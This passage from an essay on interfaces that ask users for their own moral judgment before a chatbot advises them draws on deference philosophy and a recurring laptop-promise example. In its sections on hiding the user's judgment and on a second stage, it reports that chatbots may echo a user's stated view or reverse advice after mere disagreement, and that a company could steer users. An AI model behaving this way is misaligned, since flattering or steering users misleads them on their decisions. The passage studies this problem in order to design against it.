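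The seller's description of the dilemma can still reveal which answer they want. "My uncle is holding me to $200" suggests a different answer from "I promised my uncle the laptop for $200." *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who already try to avoid this by asking neutral questions. The interface could also have a program rewrite the story in the third person. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this to Reddit posts, 27% of the verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits, though these figures don't measure whether the new verdicts were better. An interface could also borrow ELEPHANT's method by having the model answer the uncle's version of the story too, and warn the seller if the two recommendations conflict.

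Hiding the judgment also prevents a chatbot from using each user's rating to choose which way to push them. A company could still push every user in the same direction or invent an assessment of the seller's values, since the assessments in the kidney experiments were invented without access to any judgment.

The main drawback of hiding the user's judgment and reasons from the model is that it can't reply to those reasons. If the seller's hidden note says "He told me yesterday that he doesn't need it any more", the model will defend a promise that the uncle may already have released the seller from. The interface could ask for all the relevant facts before it asks for a judgment, but people don't always separate the two. For example, "He can easily afford $300" is both a fact about the uncle and an argument for taking the money.

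A second stage could recover much of what is lost. After showing the advice, the interface would send the seller's answer and reasons to the model and ask it to respond. The model might then change its advice to agree with the seller even though the seller had offered nothing new, so the original advice should stay visible. The seller could then see whether the recommendation changed because of a new fact or only because they had disagreed.

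No published experiment seems to have tested this remedy with people seeking moral advice. The studies with fixed advice come closest. Their texts could not adapt to participants' answers, so their results may describe a hidden-judgment design better than an ordinary chatbot. A direct test could begin without participants. Researchers would collect sellers' descriptions and judgments, generate one reply to each description with the judgment and one without it, and count how often the recommendations differ. They could then randomly assign new sellers to see one kind of reply, and measure their final choice and how sure they have become.

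## Whether people should judge first on moral questions

The case for and against judge-first designs rests partly on philosophical argument. Even if experiments established exactly how judging first changes people's use of moral advice, a designer would still have to decide whether the advice should get people to act rightly, help them see why an act is right, or leave them with a decision they can answer for. Much of the philosophical argument predates chatbots and concerns moral deference.

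### Understanding the reasons

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Most people follow a map app without hesitation, but many feel something is wrong with relying on Google Morals even if they know it is reliable, so their unease is not just a fear of bad answers.

Howell does not count it as deference when someone sees the reason behind a piece of advice and believes the advice for that reason. A seller can therefore read the chatbot's advice first without deferring to it. A seller can also type "take the $300" first and still defer completely, by dropping that answer as soon as the chatbot disagrees.

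The best-known explanation of the unease comes from the philosopher Alison Hills. Deference can give people moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats as a set of six abilities. A seller who understands why the promise matters can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. The seller can also work out what to do from the reasons, give the reasons for the right action, and do both of these in similar cases. For instance, if the reason for keeping the promise is that the uncle is counting on the laptop, the seller can see that a promise to sell a bicycle matters less once the buyer has found another bicycle.

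Hills values understanding because it helps people judge new cases correctly and lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. On her view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right acts rightly, but the action has no moral worth.

Judging first ensures that people attempt a judgment, but not that they understand the issue. A seller who types "keep the promise" has not shown any of the six abilities, and one who adds a reason may only be repeating a phrase. The interface could test the seller's understanding by asking a question after the advice, such as "Would your answer change if your uncle had already bought another laptop?" That question works equally well whether or not the seller judged first.

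A better argument appeals to practice. Hills holds that people develop these abilities by exercising them, and someone who only asks for verdicts gets little exercise. A judge-first step gives users some practice, but without correction, practice can strengthen bad habits. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) compares learning to recognise unfairness with learning to read X-rays, where a trainee does well to ask a more experienced supervisor. A defender of judging first can reply that the trainee should write down a reading before asking, then compare it with the supervisor's. This reply is reasonable, but a later test may show who read the X-ray correctly, and no comparable test settles who was right about the uncle.

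People may also gain understanding from the advice itself. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes cooperative testimony from testimony that people simply defer to, and argues that the cooperative kind can give people moral understanding. If so, a seller who works through the reasons with a chatbot may gain as much understanding as one who had to give a verdict first.

Howell thinks that someone who defers on a moral question can lack more than understanding. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, and so has to ask Google whether causing needless pain is bad. Ursula explains her reasons poorly but reliably feels and does the right thing. Urkel can justify his judgments far better, but he seems to be the one who is missing something. Howell concludes that a borrowed moral belief may come without the feelings and motives that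 normally go with it, and may not connect with the person's other beliefs. He thinks the fault is in the person's character rather than in the act of deferring, which is often the right thing to do.

This gives judge-first designs a different rationale. A seller who has to answer before reading four fluent sentences about what an extra $100 could buy may notice some unease about facing the uncle. However, the prompt can only draw out a feeling that already exists, and Urkel would have nothing to type. Hills also doubts that deference is especially to blame. People can "just see" that an act is right without caring much about it or connecting it to anything else they believe, and trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards a more integrated view.

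### Deferring to a better judge

Other philosophers think the suspicion of deference is mostly a mistake. Sliwa describes a couple, Tom and Sara, who are planning a wedding. Sara's parents have offered less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether they may ask Tom's wealthier parents for more. Since they would have to pay any shortfall themselves, they don't trust their own sense of what is fair, so they ask a friend. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with taking the friend's word, because the friend has no stake in the answer and may also be better at judging what is fair.

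David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to an expert. But he grants that deference seems "fishy", and traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment. Roughly, people ought to care about the uncle himself, not only about doing whatever turns out to be right.

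These defences depend on the adviser being a better judge, but Sliwa argues that testimony is not a reliable guide to a controversial moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet or a fake, you can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert you happen to ask. Everyday dilemmas may often be controversial among AI advisers, since *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research in which different language models seldom agreed about them. A seller who defers to a chatbot about the laptop may therefore get an answer that depends on which chatbot they use.

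The two sides partly agree. Hills accepts advice that people assess critically, and she accepts that some adults should defer because their own judgment is too biased or flawed. She compares them to someone who can't stop at one glass of wine and so should not try to imitate a temperate person who has just one. A 2013 blog post, *testimony and moral understanding*, grants that understanding is worth more than bare knowledge, but denies that this is a reason to disregard reliable testimony.

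None of these positions requires people to record a verdict before hearing advice. Hills's view supports getting people to assess the advice they read, but they can do that after reading it. They may well need prompting, since Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT swayed people whether or not it gave an argument. Landes and colleagues point out that someone who weighs the reasons doesn't have to trust the source, because a distrusted source can still make a good point.

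### A second opinion

The case for judging first is stronger when the person wants a second opinion, because agreement between two judges is better evidence when neither has copied the other. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. The seller alone would be right 70% of the time and the chatbot 80%, and their errors are unrelated. If they judge separately, both are right in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 62% of cases, and their shared answer is right in about 90% of those (56/62).

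If the seller reads the advice first and simply adopts it half the time, the two agree more often, in 81% of cases, but their shared answer is right only 84% of the time. If the seller always adopts the advice, they always agree, and the shared answer is right 80% of the time, as often as the chatbot alone.

When the two judge separately and disagree, the chatbot is right about 63% of the time, so in this example the seller should end up with the chatbot's answer whether or not they agree. Judging first gives the seller a better idea of how far to trust that answer. The seller can reasonably stop there if they agree, since the answer is then 90% likely to be right, but if they disagree it is worth asking someone else, perhaps the uncle.

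*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The paper proposes that the surgeon form a judgment first and then consult an AI trained on the surgeon's own choices in hundreds of earlier test cases. The AI predicts what the surgeon would say if free of ignorance, confusion and bias. The surgeon still makes the decision, but has reason to be more confident if the prediction matches the judgment, and to stop and reflect if it doesn't, consulting others, such as the hospital's ethics committee, if there is time.

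This AI learned from the surgeon, so it is not a separate judge of the kind the calculation assumes. It could catch a lapse caused by tiredness, or a passing preference for a likeable patient. But a prejudice the surgeon has held for years would have shaped the training cases, so the AI might repeat it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would try to correct for this by withholding facts such as race and wealth, but they acknowledge that other details, such as a postcode, can stand in for them. An ordinary chatbot has not learned from the user's past choices, but it may have prejudices of its own, and it can echo a judgment the user has typed into the chat.

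Judgments made at separate times can also rest on the same evidence. The seller and the chatbot both rely on the seller's account of the deal. If that account leaves out the uncle's deposit, they can agree and both be wrong. Hiding the seller's first judgment from the chatbot would not help, but asking a friend who knows the uncle might.

The calculation also assumes a right answer, which makes it hard to apply to contested dilemmas, though part of the argument still holds for them. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal, not to an expert. If the seller and the chatbot were equally reliable and disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right. The seller would have no reason to give way, but good reason to look at the arguments again. Only a seller who already has a view can discover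 such a disagreement.

### Who answers for the decision

The seller, not the chatbot, will have to face the uncle. Sliwa describes a woman who asks her mother about every hard moral decision and then blames her mother when things go badly. Sliwa argues that the woman isn't really asking for moral advice, because she wants someone else to take the decision and the blame. People could use a chatbot in the same way. Recording their own judgment first makes it a little harder to blame the chatbot, since the record shows what they thought before they heard any advice.

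Responsibility matters more when the decision concerns another person's life or freedom. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that it would be unjust for a machine to decide some of these cases, even if human experts agreed with its decision. On this view, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision.

*Justifiability and AI* describes a patient, Tom, who asks why an automated system has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. Software can produce an explanation afterwards by building a simplified model of the system, but that explanation does not give the reason that motivated the decision. It also does not give Tom a good moral reason, because the technique does not reliably track moral considerations. A surgeon who had judged the case first could at least tell Tom what had seemed important to them.

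But the surgeon's note is useful to Tom only if it explains the decision that was carried out. If the surgeon first ranked Tom high and then accepted the AI's low ranking, the note explains a ranking that was not used. To make the decision traceable, the surgeon needs to add a second entry saying whether the advice changed the ranking and why. With both entries, an auditor could also see how often the AI changes the surgeon's mind.

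The argument is weaker for private decisions, because people can own a choice that began as advice. Howell makes the related point that someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong can afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, and not because the priest said so. A seller who keeps the promise on a chatbot's recommendation is just as answerable to the uncle as one who thought of it alone. The record could also protect the wrong party. A company whose chatbot gave terrible advice could point to the user's typed sentence and say that the user had already decided.

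### When the first judgment is the problem

A first judgment may be prejudiced or self-serving. In another of Sliwa's cases, Susan's friends keep playing pranks on a new girl in her class. They call it teasing, and Susan can't tell whether it is bullying. She suspects that she is going easy on them because they are her friends, so she asks someone else. Suppose she asks a judge-first chatbot, which requires her to give her own verdict first, and she types "just teasing". If writing down a moral view commits people to it, as writing down an estimate did in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, the chatbot has strengthened the bias she was trying to escape.

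More thought may not help Susan. Sliwa notes that Susan can know she is biased without knowing by how much, and that if she tries to compensate she may overreact to harmless jokes. Sliwa also warns that people who keep deliberating after good advice may rationalise it away. Deliberating beforehand carries a similar danger, because a seller who has spent five minutes building a case for the $300 can use that case to dismiss the advice.

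Defenders of judging first can answer that Susan brings her bias to the advice whether or not she types her view first. If she types it, she can compare it with the advice and perhaps notice what she left out. Some people in the moral experiments did change their recorded answers, which makes the objection less worrying, though most of those experiments had no advice-first group for comparison. The objection is most serious for people like Susan, who ask because they distrust their own verdict.

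Such people could list considerations instead of giving a verdict. Susan might write that the new girl has stopped coming to lunch, that her friends say they are joking, and that she doesn't want to lose them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg offer some support for this, reporting from their work on kidney allocation that people seem better at identifying which features matter than at saying how much weight each should have when they conflict. A list uses the stronger ability and doesn't commit anyone to a side. It also gives the chatbot facts it wouldn't get if the person wrote down only a verdict and kept it hidden.

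Their surveys asked people not only what should influence who gets a kidney but also what should not, and the vast majority ruled out race, religion and wealth, among other things. A chatbot could likewise ask Susan what should not affect her answer. If she writes "that they're my friends," it would be useful for her to see that in her own words before she reads any advice.

A user's list of considerations can still be slanted, and it leaves the chatbot to weigh them. Howell discusses a person who asks a priest to act as a "moral calculator", applying the person's own values to a hard case. He finds this somewhat troubling, though less so than adopting new values on the priest's word. A list also loses the benefit of a second opinion, because the user has no verdict to compare with the chatbot's. Designers should ask for a verdict if they mainly want to give users an independent check, and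 for considerations if they mainly worry about self-serving answers.

### Being made to answer

An adult who asks a question may resent having to answer it first. The objection is that forcing people to do so is paternalistic, because it interferes with their choices for their own good. Howell's character Gary distrusts his moral intuitions and lacks the patience for moral theory, so he looks up every moral question on Google Morals and follows the answer. Howell thinks something is wrong with Gary, but not that he lacks autonomy. Gary chose freely to defer, and everyone's actions depend on many outside influences. A designer therefore can't easily appeal to Gary's autonomy to justify forcing him to judge first.

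Asking people to judge first may be only a small imposition. Friends often ask "Well, what do you think?" before giving advice, and few people take offence. But a friend can see when the question is unwelcome and drop it, whereas a strict judge-first interface asks everyone. It is hard to say how much people would mind, because the participants who rated forcing in the food experiment did not have to answer personal questions.

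Another answer is that the seller's choice also affects the uncle, and a rule that protects other people is not paternalistic in the usual sense. This would justify forcing people to judge first only if doing so led them to treat others better, which no experiment has established. Judging first may instead make the seller more attached to the $300.

A visible "skip" link would answer most of the objection. The drawback is that the people surest of their answer may be the most likely to skip, and Gary would skip every time. The step would no longer force anyone to judge first, but it would still reach people who would think about their own view if asked. For private questions this seems a reasonable tradeoff, because there is little evidence that forcing people to judge first does any good.

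People in distress or danger need more than a link. Suppose a woman writes, "I promised my partner I would never tell anyone what happens at home. Would it be wrong to break that promise?" Like the laptop question, this is phrased as a question about promises. If the chatbot first asked for her own view, it would delay help and might seem to doubt her. It should tell her at once that she may speak to someone, and how to reach help. Even Howell, a critic of deference, says that normal people should certainly defer when the situation is urgent and the consequences of doing nothing are dire.

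The software has to recognise the danger from a message that may barely hint at it, and it will sometimes fail. This is a reason to let every user skip the step, not only those the software identifies as at risk. Lack of time is not enough reason by itself to drop the step. The surgeon at 3 a.m. had only minutes, but would have to make a judgment anyway and could do so before looking at the AI's answer. The decision should depend on whether the step would delay help and whether the person is in a state to take it.

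### Which questions suit forcing

Moral questions differ too much for one rule about whether people should judge first. Many contain factual questions, such as whether the uncle could find a similar laptop elsewhere for $200. Hills and Howell both accept deference on facts, so their arguments give little reason to make people judge those questions first. The reason to do so would be to prevent ordinary overreliance, and the experiments on questions with right answers apply more directly to these factual questions than to the rest of the dilemma. Howell adds that when the moral stakes are very high, taking someone's word even for the facts may be irresponsible.

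Making people judge first can be absurd when one option is clearly wrong. Sliwa imagines Sam, who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is disturbing that Sam doesn't know, but since he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. A friend who asked for Sam's own view before answering would delay the rescue.

Repeated professional decisions are almost the opposite case. Professionals have to form judgments anyway, owe other people an explanation, and make enough decisions for an auditor to find a pattern. The main danger of having them judge first is that they come to treat that judgment as a formality.

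The table applies the arguments to each type of question. Its entries are conclusions from argument, not experimental results.

| Type of question | For forcing | Against forcing | What the arguments favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual matters inside a moral choice, such as what a similar laptop costs | Users may catch a factual error they would otherwise accept | Deferring on facts is normally fine, and a guess adds little | Give the answer with a source, and force a check only if an error would be costly |
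| Clear wrongs, such as letting a child drown to save a suit | Some practice in judging | A wrong first answer could do harm, and the right one is not in doubt | Answer at once and give the reason |
| Contested dilemmas, such as the promise to the uncle | No adviser can simply settle the matter, and users with their own view can notice a disagreement | The first view may be self-serving and may harden, and some adults will resent the question | Ask for a verdict or a list of considerations, and let users skip |
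| Urgent cases, such as a threat at home | Very little, unless the person must decide anyway and can do so in seconds | Delay can cause harm, and a person in distress may be unable to answer | Help first, and leave any questions until later |
| Repeated professional decisions, such as who gets a kidney | A separate check on the AI, continued practice, and a decision that someone can explain | The step takes time, may become routine, and can preserve a lasting prejudice | Require a first judgment, plus a reason whenever the advice changes it |
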